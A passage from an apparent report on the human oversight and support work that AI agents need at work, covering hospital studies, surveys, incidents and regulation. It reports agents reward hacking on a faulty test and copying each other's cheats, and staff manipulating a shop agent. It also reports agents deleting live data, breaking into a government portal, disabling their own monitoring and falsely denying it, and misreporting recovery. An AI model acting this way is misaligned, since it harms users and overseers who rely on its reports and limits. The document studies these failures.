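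The developer would also depend on the automated reviewer to notice the danger. An early version of auto mode missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic advised against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

Some developers already divide their attention in this way. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when necessary, but he goes back to approving the agent's work himself when it reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a paper on a tool for overseeing several coding agents, recommends teaching people how to supervise them, including where to set checkpoints and how to divide attention between sessions.

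The benefits companies report can still leave out the work of reviewing. Anthropic says auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Colleagues often have to review a pull request before the team accepts it, so more pull requests can mean more work for them. The figure measures only output, much as hospital robot companies count deliveries.

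This supports the prediction that organizations leave support work out of the savings they report. The timings also show that this work takes significant time once someone runs several agents. But neither the logs nor the experiments show whether employers set aside hours for it, so testing the other half of the prediction requires evidence from workplaces.

### Agents that copy a forbidden shortcut

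AI agents can also depart from procedure, sometimes in ways that make their work pass inspection. One example is reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a system grades the work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether agents learn reward hacking from each other. Each working session counted as one agent.

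The agents received programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. Their instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code and failing, or by stopping to report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer wherever the test required it.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Agents in teams could also read a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted, which showed whether the automatic check had accepted each submission. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

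Even without an example to copy, 33 percent of team agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. The rule against cheating was the same in both cases, but the extra sentence indicated what the system would reward.

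Cheating spread among agents even when a reviewer caught it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record had no label on the cheat, compared with 82 percent if the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat.

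Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. No agent cheated on a second problem in these networks. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but the effect mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

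When a system accepts an agent's cheat, the record looks correct, as it did when the Australian nurses signed for bedside checks that had not happened. But the nurses were often short of time or trying to protect patients, while the agents had no other duties. Vaid's results point to simpler causes for the agents' cheating, a signal that the system accepts the cheat and an example of how to do it.

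The experiments do not show how often this happens at work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, used only programming problems with a faulty test, and ran most sessions on a single OpenAI model. Models also differ widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

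Copying adds to the work of overseeing a team of agents, because a person who rejects one agent's cheat may also have to check the work of every agent that saw it. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before the system accepts anything. When the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop other agents from copying it.

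## Field studies and surveys of AI in organizations

Researchers who spend time in a workplace can find out who does the support work for an AI system and whether those people have been given time for it. Two detailed studies of this kind took place in American hospitals before AI agents were common. The tools in these hospitals had less freedom than an agent because they only gave opinions or warnings and left all action to people. But staff still had to decide how far to trust the tools and who would deal with the results.

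### Three radiology departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists, doctors who diagnose illness from medical images, at a large teaching hospital. They observed the radiologists for more than 500 hours over ten months from January 2019 and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments each had an AI tool for one kind of diagnosis. Radiologists made their own judgment before looking at the tool's result, which came with no explanation and usually differed from theirs.

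| | Chest | Breast | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age (how mature a child's skeleton is) |
| Workload | High | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Seven or eight bone ages a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses |
| Main evidence for a check | Scans in thin slices, with adjustable contrast | Eight mammogram images | One x-ray and a textbook |
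| Usual response to a different result | Investigated it and often changed their judgment | Glanced at it and ignored it | Looked at the x-ray again and kept their judgment |

When the tool marked three possible growths that a chest radiologist had not noted, he examined each on the scan, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. A breast radiologist said of her department's tool, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it." In the children's department, a radiologist judged a boy's bone age to be between eight and nine, while the tool's estimate was close to ten. She compared the x-ray with the textbook again, found nothing new, and decided the tool was wrong.

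All three departments had similar, mostly positive attitudes to new technology, so general resistance to AI does not explain the difference. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the difference depended on whether the tool made radiologists more certain, how little time they had, and how much other evidence they could use to check a result. The first two correspond to benefit and workload, the causes named in the prediction that some units will oversee an agent better than others, and the third adds to that prediction. The children's radiologists had been enthusiastic about their tool, but they could not tell from a single x-ray why its result differed from theirs. The developers' method could highlight which parts of an x-ray had most influenced the result, but the hospital's version did not include this feature.

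The comparison is weaker than the one between hospital wards with the same robot, because each department had a different tool. It also can't show which radiologists were right, since the researchers did not know what later happened to the patients. In one case, a breast radiologist had called a patient back because of an area that the tool had not marked. A colleague looked at the new images and judged the area harmless, so following the tool might have spared the patient a second visit. But the tool also marked a lot of normal tissue, so ignoring it may have been sensible most of the time. The study shows that departments differed in how seriously they considered their tools' results, but not that some oversaw their tool well and others badly.

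Radiologists in all three departments looked at the tools' results, so a usage log would have shown little difference between the departments. They all spent extra time on the tools, even in simple cases. Companies tend to sell such tools by promising efficiency, and a manager who believes the promise may give radiologists less time per patient. The radiologists would then have less time to investigate results they disagreed with, and those investigations made the tool useful in the chest department.

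### Nurses and a sepsis warning

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors can treat if they recognize it early. In November 2018, Duke University's health system introduced Sepsis Watch, a tablet app that estimates every hour how likely each emergency patient is to develop sepsis. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) studied the rollout and found that much of the app's success depended on the hospital's rapid response nurses.

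*How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023), a reprinted magazine article, reports that the emergency doctors had no time to watch another app, so the project team gave it to the nurses, who already monitored patients. If it flagged a patient, a nurse had to phone the doctor in charge, who would decide whether to start treatment. This reversed the usual chain of command, and the nurses often didn't know the doctors they were calling.

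Royer (2020), summarizing *Repairing Innovation*, points out that the nurses had not seen the patients either. Some doctors responded with indifference or suspicion. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, the nurse practitioner Dina Sarro said she had no good answer when they asked why the app had flagged someone, "because it's based on an algorithm".

To make their calls more welcome, the nurses covered several patients in one call a day, when the doctors were least busy. A TUG cannot adjust its timing this way. But waiting for the daily call could also delay a warning about an illness that needs early treatment, which may have left some patients worse off. Head nurses also held pizza parties to win over their own colleagues.

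Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", because a new system breaks existing habits and relationships that people then have to mend. They found that nurses did most of it and that such work often goes unseen and undervalued. This only partly supports the prediction that support work will fall on people without time for it, because the hospital had chosen the nurses to watch the app and the task fitted their job. Winning over the doctors was an additional task, though.

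The nurses' calls also make the app's benefits hard to measure. Managers and clinicians credited Sepsis Watch with greatly reducing deaths, but Hao describes their evidence as anecdotal. According to Royer, Elish and Watkins wondered whether the calls had improved care by reminding doctors about sepsis, regardless of what the app predicted. If so, another hospital that bought the app without giving nurses time to make the calls might gain very little. The original hospital could have tested this by having nurses make reminder calls without the app for some weeks and comparing the results.

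Unexplained warnings have also been a problem outside Duke and after the first years of such systems. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (February 2026) reports that nurses still carry the risk when alerts are wrong or come without a reason.

### An agent that reads patients' notes

Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, planned support for an AI agent from early on. Some cancer patients there receive drugs that act on the immune system and can harm many organs. The signs of these side effects are often buried in doctors' notes. Every morning at five, a program collects the notes of patients who have had the drugs in the past year, and an agent looks for side effects, grades their severity and gives its evidence. Research staff check the results before using them.

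For *A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice*, Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had worked on a clinical AI agent or the systems it needed, including technical staff, managers, doctors and the research coordinators who used its output. The team estimates that less than 20 percent of its effort went into the model and its instructions, and more than 80 percent into getting the agent to work in the hospitals.

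Much of this other work happened only once. For example, staff spent about six months labeling old notes so they could check the agent's answers, and then the agent ran for three months while only the team could see its alerts. As with the guided vehicles, setup work is different from daily support, so the 80 percent does not estimate how much support work a finished agent needs.

Some of the work never ends, however. The model's supplier released updates about once a month, and each could change the agent's behavior. The team also had to rebuild parts of the system every few months because the software tools kept changing. Continued checks matter because a medical program can get worse without anyone noticing. Another article, in Scientific American, describes a program that predicted which patients were likely to die so that doctors would discuss treatment with them. A routine check found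 that its predictions had become 7 percentage points less accurate during the pandemic and that it had failed to prompt hundreds of these discussions.

How much work it takes to check the agent also depends on which mistakes the hospital wants to find. In tests, the agent found about 84 percent of the side effects, and about 95 percent of those it reported were real. If the notes contained 100 side effects, the agent would report about 88, of which 84 would be real and four false. Staff could catch the four false ones by checking the 88 reports, but to find the 16 side effects the agent missed, someone would have to read the notes it hadn't flagged, which is the slow work it was supposed to replace.

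Mass General Brigham is a counterexample to the prediction that organizations will leave support work unplanned. It created a team to help projects find the data they needed, paid engineers to turn prototypes into reliable software, and wrote down who was responsible for each decision before work began. Gallifant and colleagues also count monitoring as an ongoing cost and warn that freeing 10 percent of a clinician's time on a task doesn't cut costs by 10 percent. They planned to measure how much time the agent saved its reviewers as its use grew, but had not yet done so, so the hospital didn't know whether the agent saved more time than the support work took.

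Few organizations have as much money and expertise as a large research hospital, and the team was studying its own project. Walsh reports in *5 'heavy lifts' of deploying AI agents* that Kellogg expects companies in fields such as retail can do less of this work because mistakes there are less dangerous. They may also do less because nobody has planned for it. To tell the two cases apart, a firm would have to look at how many mistakes got through as well as how much work it did.

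### A shop that staff could talk into discounts

People can interfere with an agent even when the agent places no burden on them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that one of its Claude models ran in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat program, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

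Anthropic's employees persuaded the agent to hand out discount codes, and others then used those codes to get their own prices reduced. The agent also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the 25 percent staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff, the agent said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also made mistakes that nobody had talked it into, such as telling customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and the shop lost money.

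Anthropic's second account of *Project Vend* (2025) reports better results with newer models and tools. The agent could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic considers this requirement one of the most useful changes. The shop now rarely had a loss-making week, and it opened branches in New York and London.

Anthropic had also added a second agent as chief executive to control the first. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model, so they shared many weaknesses. Other organizations that use one agent to supervise another could have the same problem.

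People still had to step in. The agents were about to agree to a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance when an employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. In a vote on the executive's name, another employee convinced the shopkeeper that a colleague called Mihir had won, and it announced him as the new chief executive. The people running the project had to take the position back from him.

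The staff's behavior does not fit the prediction that people will obstruct an agent if it burdens them without benefiting them. The shop was convenient for them, and tricking the agent got them cheap goods and some fun. The porters in Sønderborg wanted the robots out of their way, whereas these employees needed the agent to keep working so they could exploit it. A company whose agent handles refunds could expect some customers to exploit it too, even if they were glad to have the service.

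It was also not hard to tell interference from malfunction in the shop, because the chat messages showed who had asked for what. This is evidence against the second half of the prediction, at least where an agent's instructions and conversations are recorded. Somebody still had to read the messages, since a sales report would have shown only that the shop was losing money.

The shop provides limited evidence about ordinary workplaces. Anthropic's employees knew it was an experiment, and the company saw their tricks as a useful way to test it. Both phases also used models from 2025, so they are a poor guide to how easily someone could talk a current agent into a discount.

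The Duke nurses are another exception to the prediction. They made the system work despite extra duties and awkward phone calls. They may have felt that they benefited if a patient did, and the project team had asked for their opinions throughout. The emergency doctors fit the prediction somewhat better. Many did not see sepsis as a priority in their department, and some found the calls a nuisance. But they reacted with indifference or suspicion rather than sabotage, much as the breast radiologists ignored their tool. Ignoring a system is probably more common than sabotaging it, because it is easier and carries less risk of punishment.

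Researchers could miss such responses if they looked only for faults in the system. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, a 2026 paper that draws on fieldwork in a preventive care program, criticizes earlier theories for tracing such problems to design and neglecting how users' actions may contribute to them.

### What surveys count as sabotage

Surveys that suggest sabotage of AI at work is common mostly count other behavior as sabotage. The best-known figures come from Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Their first survey covered 1,600 American employees and executives at companies using AI, according to The Star's *Survey* (2025). Of the employees, 31 percent admitted to behavior that, according to Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI*, "could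 be classed as sabotage".

The second survey, in 2026, covered 2,400 people in the United States, Britain and other parts of Europe, half of them senior executives. Fortune (2026) reports that 29 percent of employees admitted to sabotage, as did 44 percent of those in Generation Z, the youngest group. The small change from 31 percent in the first survey does not show that sabotage declined, because the second survey included more countries.

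The surveys include several kinds of behavior that researchers of hospital robots would keep apart:

| Behavior in the surveys | Closest equivalent among the robot studies |
|---|---|
| Using AI tools that the company has not approved | Workaround |
| Putting confidential information into such tools | Workaround, with a risk of leaks |
| Refusing to use AI | Doing the robot's task by hand |
| Deliberately producing poor work with AI | Sabotage |
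| Changing performance records to make AI look worse | Sabotage |

An employee who uses an unapproved chatbot to finish a report may be breaking an important rule, but isn't resisting AI and might even be more enthusiastic about it than the employer. In the first survey, only about one in ten respondents said they had gone further than using unapproved tools or hiding security problems. That group includes people who had only refused to use AI, so the surveys don't clearly show how many employees deliberately interfered with it.

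Writer also has an interest in the result, because a company that worries about employees using unapproved tools is a likely customer for an approved one. That is a reason to look closely at what "sabotage" covers, though it doesn't mean the answers are false. The same research also found that an overwhelming majority of the 1,600 people in the first survey were optimistic about their company's plans for AI, according to IAPP's *Survey explores how employees really feel about workplace AI*.

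Writer surveyed people who used AI at work, so it left out anyone who avoided AI completely. Writer also announced in 2026 that 60 percent of companies plan to lay off employees who won't adopt AI. If employees believe this, those who dislike the tools have a good reason to pretend to use them, as the workers in Grudin's account did with their project software. A count of how often people open an AI tool would then overstate how much they actually use it.

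The headline figures compare age groups, so they do not test whether people burdened by AI obstruct it more than people who benefit. Young employees may be more hostile to AI, or they may just use more unapproved tools. Law (2026) argues that the problem is how companies introduce AI, not the generation using it. That would fit the hospital studies, but the survey doesn't test it either. To test either idea, researchers would have to ask people in the same company what an agent had added to their work and taken away from it, and compare their answers with what they admitted doing.

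Hidden use of AI seems to be falling. WalkMe, another software company, commissioned a survey of 2,037 working American adults that was published in August 2026. In it, 32.5 percent admitted passing off AI work as their own, down from 48.7 percent a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (2026). The share who admitted pretending in a meeting to know about AI fell from 45.2 to 28.3 percent. People may have become more open about their use of AI, or less willing to admit hiding it.

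Hidden use makes human oversight harder because a manager may not know there is anything to oversee. It also conceals support work. If an employee gets a draft from an AI tool in five minutes and spends an hour correcting it, a manager who doesn't know about the tool will count the whole hour as writing time. If the employee reports only the five minutes, the tool will look far more efficient than it is.

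### Whether acceptance grows with use

Familiarity with an AI tool does not always make people like it more. The breast radiologists had used theirs for several years, with regular updates, and their low opinion of it came from that experience. The chest radiologists had also had their tool for several years, but one who had moved from a hospital without it called it "mission-critical". When it failed to load one afternoon, a colleague phoned for help, worked on another patient while she waited, and then reluctantly finished the diagnosis without it. In the children's department, early enthusiasm turned into frustration.

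Experience in these departments suggests that people learn whether a tool is worth the trouble by using it. Early opinions, good or bad, are therefore a poor guide to later ones. This could also explain why nurses came to like RobCab while many kitchen workers in Sønderborg avoided their robots.

At Duke, the project's leaders also regularly showed senior clinicians evidence that the system was useful, and the clinicians gave it more support as the results came in. Hao reports Elish's view that it helped to have Duke's own clinicians in charge and to build the app for that one emergency department. A company that buys a standard agent for all its offices would have neither advantage.

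The clearest case of workers welcoming an agent from the start is that of the research coordinators at Mass General Brigham. They first tried it on old records, and their feedback was good enough for the team to move to the next stage. Reading patients' notes had been slow work, so the agent could save time for the same people who had to check it. Grudin recommended this arrangement for group software. The coordinators may not keep checking carefully, though, because only about one report in 20 is expected to be wrong.

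In Anthropic's office, having a shop run by AI became "surprisingly normal", and employees gradually stopped trying to trick the shopkeeper, partly because the novelty had worn off. Someone who looked only at the number of incidents might have concluded that the agent had become much harder to fool. Anthropic did not rely on the incident count and handed the agent over to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who soon found creative ways to get things for free.

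## Incident reports and rules: who answers for an agent's actions

Since mid-2025, reporters and companies have described several cases in which an AI agent did damage at work or accessed systems it should not have. These cases help test the prediction that faults will persist without a named and available person to deal with them, and that blame will fall on whoever was nearest. The relevant details in each case are what the agent was allowed to do, who was supposed to be watching it, who noticed the problem, who was blamed and what changed afterward.

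### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. Nine days into the work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters, but this was only a request, and the agent could still change the database at any time. The app used the same database for testing and for real data, though Lemkin had assumed there were two. After the deletion he tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds, according to his post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

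Lemkin was the only overseer, and he discovered the loss himself. The agent then reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin got the data back with Replit's rollback function. The agent had no access to Replit's documentation, which described the function. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a report. The kitchen's map in Sønderborg showed too little, but it gave no one false information about how to fix a robot.

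Lemkin mainly blamed Replit, although SaaStr concedes the mistaken assumption about the database. The Stack was less sympathetic and quoted the documentation on rollback. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company then began automatically separating test databases from live ones, made old versions easier to restore, gave the agent the missing documentation, and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. SaaStr doubts that this mode amounts to a real freeze. Separating the databases is probably the most useful change, because it protects live data even when an agent ignores its instructions.

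### Two failures at Amazon

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

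In a published rebuttal, Amazon said the interruption had affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon attributed the problem to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand.

The two explanations are compatible. Overly broad permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent chose to delete. By default, Kiro asks for authorization before it acts. But the Financial Times reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would for such a change.

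"User error" also doesn't specify which user made the error. Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", so whoever set up the permissions may have made the mistake. Managers also had a part. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, they had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use of the tool and were tracking adoption. An engineer with a target like that has less reason to do a risky job by hand.

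AWS responded with staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. A second reviewer helps only if at least one of the two reads carefully. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, so two such people reviewing independently would still let through about 75 percent. AWS engineers presumably take more care with live systems than the testers did with someone else's project, but the second reviewer may relax because a colleague has already looked.

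In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in one week, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

In this case, the agent only gave advice, and a person acted on it. A company that counts only the changes its agents make would record this as a human mistake. Amazon acknowledged that its systems had let the error spread further than they should have, and said it had updated its internal guidance. It did not say whether anyone was responsible for keeping the wiki up to date.

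### A breach that nobody noticed

In June 2026, OpenAI had an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian government agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data from it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

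Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed the breach from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The breach happened on June 19, and nobody seems to have noticed at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, which was 83 days after the breach.

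OpenAI also sent its email to an address for security tips from the public. Staff found it about a day and a half later, during a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The mail carrier's complaint in Odense went astray in much the same way.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and told OpenAI's chief executive so. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. It also criticized the government, whose agencies had good procedures for malicious attacks, but not ones designed for an incident of this kind. Uncertainty about how new the incident was delayed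 wider discussion.

The Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans to create a regulator that could penalize AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review also suggested a criminal offense for companies that do not take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models and investigate incidents. Few people have the skills for this work, whereas Norwegian hospitals could train a vehicle operator in a month.

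In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thinks this may be a harmless kind of over-persistence, but has no satisfying explanation yet. It is making the monitoring harder to disable and developing tests for the behavior.

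Naming an overseer would not solve this problem, because a person who sees no alerts may assume all is well. As with Replit's databases, it is more dependable to put the monitoring where the agent cannot change it.

### Where the blame went

The cases give mixed support to the prediction:

| Case | Who was watching | Who found the fault | Who got most of the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | The user | The user | Replit |
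| AWS outage | The engineers using the agent | Not public | The user, according to Amazon |
| Medicare portal | Apparently nobody | OpenAI, in a later review | OpenAI |
| Weakened monitoring | A user and a monitoring system | OpenAI | No individual |

As predicted, the fault that nobody was watching for went unnoticed longest. But Lemkin needed the database and was bound to notice it was gone, whereas the Medicare portal kept working. A silent fault would probably last longer than an obvious one even with a good overseer, so we can't tell from these cases how much difference a named person makes.

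The prediction about blame was less accurate. Lemkin and the Australian government both blamed the company that built the agent. Only the AWS case resembles Elish's crumple zone, in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely control, and even there Amazon blamed the permissions and named no one.

Who gets the blame may depend on who tells the story. Lemkin had a large audience, and a government can easily get attention. AWS built the agent, employed the engineers and wrote the official explanation. If blame does depend on this, companies that use their own agents will tend to blame staff, and customers will tend to blame the vendor. Four cases are too few to establish this, and they leave out office workers reprimanded for an agent's mistake, because newspapers are unlikely to hear about them.

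### How incidents become public

Incident reports are good evidence that a kind of failure can happen, and often of how it happened, but poor evidence of how common it is, since nobody knows how many agents did similar work without trouble. They also leave out successful oversight, so they can't show whether assigned overseers prevent failures. If an engineer had refused to let Kiro delete the environment, for example, there would have been no outage to report.

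Companies also have some control over which incidents become public. Earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees' complaint was about executives. Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again* instead presents the company as learning of the incident from outsiders. The remedy depends on which account is right, because the employees describe a failure to disclose the incident and Insurance Business describes a failure to detect it.

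People also revise accounts of incidents. The Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon document about the shopping site's failures first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting the document was written for. The newspaper saw both versions. The deletion might have hidden an embarrassing cause or corrected a mistake. Amazon says the newspaper later corrected some of its claims. Amazon and the newspaper also disagreed about whether AWS had a second outage involving AI. An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

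Incident databases inherit these problems and can add new ones. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry on Lemkin's case with an AI-generated summary, refers to permanent data loss, but Lemkin recovered the data. The entry is dated July 19, the same day he posted that the rollback had worked, so it may have been written before his post.

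The agent's own explanation is weak evidence too. Several accounts repeat that Replit's agent "panicked" when it got empty results from the database, but the word comes from the agent's own replies to Lemkin's questions. The agent was wrong about the rollback in the same period, so it could also be wrong about why it deleted the data. A log of the commands it ran would be more reliable, as Hansen's logs were in Odense.

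Reports by the companies involved are still useful. Nobody outside OpenAI could have discovered that its agents had weakened its internal monitoring. A report that embarrasses the company that wrote it is also more credible than one that clears it, although the company may have left out something more embarrassing.

### What the rules require

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for false information its chatbot gave a customer. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that travelers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused to pay. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care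 to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, while an agent might have issued the refund itself. But it clearly shows one legal answer to the responsibility gap, which is that the company answers for its software and customers do not have to check one part of its website against another. The ruling did not settle who at the airline should have noticed the error, and a company can accept liability without assigning anyone to read what its chatbot tells customers.

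The European Union's AI Act has more detailed rules on how organizations should arrange oversight. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. The article also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

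Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the systems, keep the logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. These duties start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

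They would probably not have applied to any of the four cases, even in Europe, because writing software and searching for statistics are not on the high-risk list. An agent can do a lot of damage in a job the law classes as low-risk. A different part of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to report serious incidents. OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission about the German wiki after the story became public.

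Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, fits these cases better. It advises organizations to limit an agent's access to tools and data before it starts work, and to decide when a person must approve its actions. It also recommends checking whether this approval still works, since reviewers get tired of alerts and come to trust the system. Limited access would have protected Lemkin's database, and approval before a deletion might have prevented the AWS outage. But the framework is voluntary, so it does little for an organization that has not thought about the problem.

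### Overseers on paper

Delivery robots are a useful test of these rules because we know which hospital arrangements worked. Staff could phone the technician in Aabenraa, just as they could phone Hansen in Odense, so on paper the technician looked nearly as good. The two differed in how much time they had, what they could see, and whether they could change the robots' routes.

| What an overseer needs | In the hospitals | In the agent cases | In the EU rules |
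|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate information | Hansen had logs, but the Sønderborg kitchen had only a map | Replit's agent gave a false report about recovery | Overseers must be able to understand and monitor the system |
| Power to stop and correct | Pharmacy assistants had no password to clear jams | Lemkin could not enforce a freeze | Overseers must be able to interrupt the system and override its output |
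| Time | The technician in Aabenraa had other duties | Services Australia checked the inbox once a day | "Necessary support", with no set hours |
| A way for outsiders to reach them | The mail carrier did not know to call Hansen | OpenAI wrote to an address for public tips | People can complain to a national authority |

The rules are strongest on information and the power to stop a system, and weakest on how much time overseers get. Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to rank 400 job applications a week. It names a personnel officer as overseer, trains the officer and lets them overrule any ranking, but gives them only two hours a week for the task, or 18 seconds per application. If a proper check takes three minutes, the officer can check 40 applications and has to trust the agent on the other 360.

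An inspector who asked for the officer's name, certificate and job description would find everything in order. A strict regulator might read "necessary support" to include working time, but the firm could argue that checking one application in ten is enough. Whether it is depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and whether they show up in a sample. If the agent wrongly rejects one applicant in 50, the firm can expect eight such mistakes a week, and the officer will see fewer than one of them on average.

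The power to stop a system is also less useful if nobody has planned what happens next, as with the stop buttons in Sønderborg. An employee who stops an agent halfway through a batch of refunds may leave some customers paid twice and others not at all. Somebody needs access to the accounts and needs to know how to check which refunds went through.

Telling workers about a system in advance, as Article 26 requires, would not have helped the porters much either, because they knew about the robots. They needed someone to change the routes or give them a reason to put up with the delay. The job guarantee in Norway and Scotland was probably worth more to workers than notice would have been.

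Keeping the robots out of the basement may have been Hansen's most effective decision. An organization can restrict an agent in a similar way by denying it access to live data or blocking irreversible actions. This leaves the overseer with fewer mistakes to catch, but it also limits the agent's usefulness, and managers who want savings will be tempted to lift the restriction after a few months without an incident.

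A drill would test the rest of the arrangement better than a job description would. The firm could plant a harmless fault in an agent's work on a Friday afternoon, without warning the overseer, and time how long someone takes to notice it, stop the agent and repair the results. It should repeat the drill when the overseer is on vacation, because Hansen was the only person overseeing the robots at Odense.
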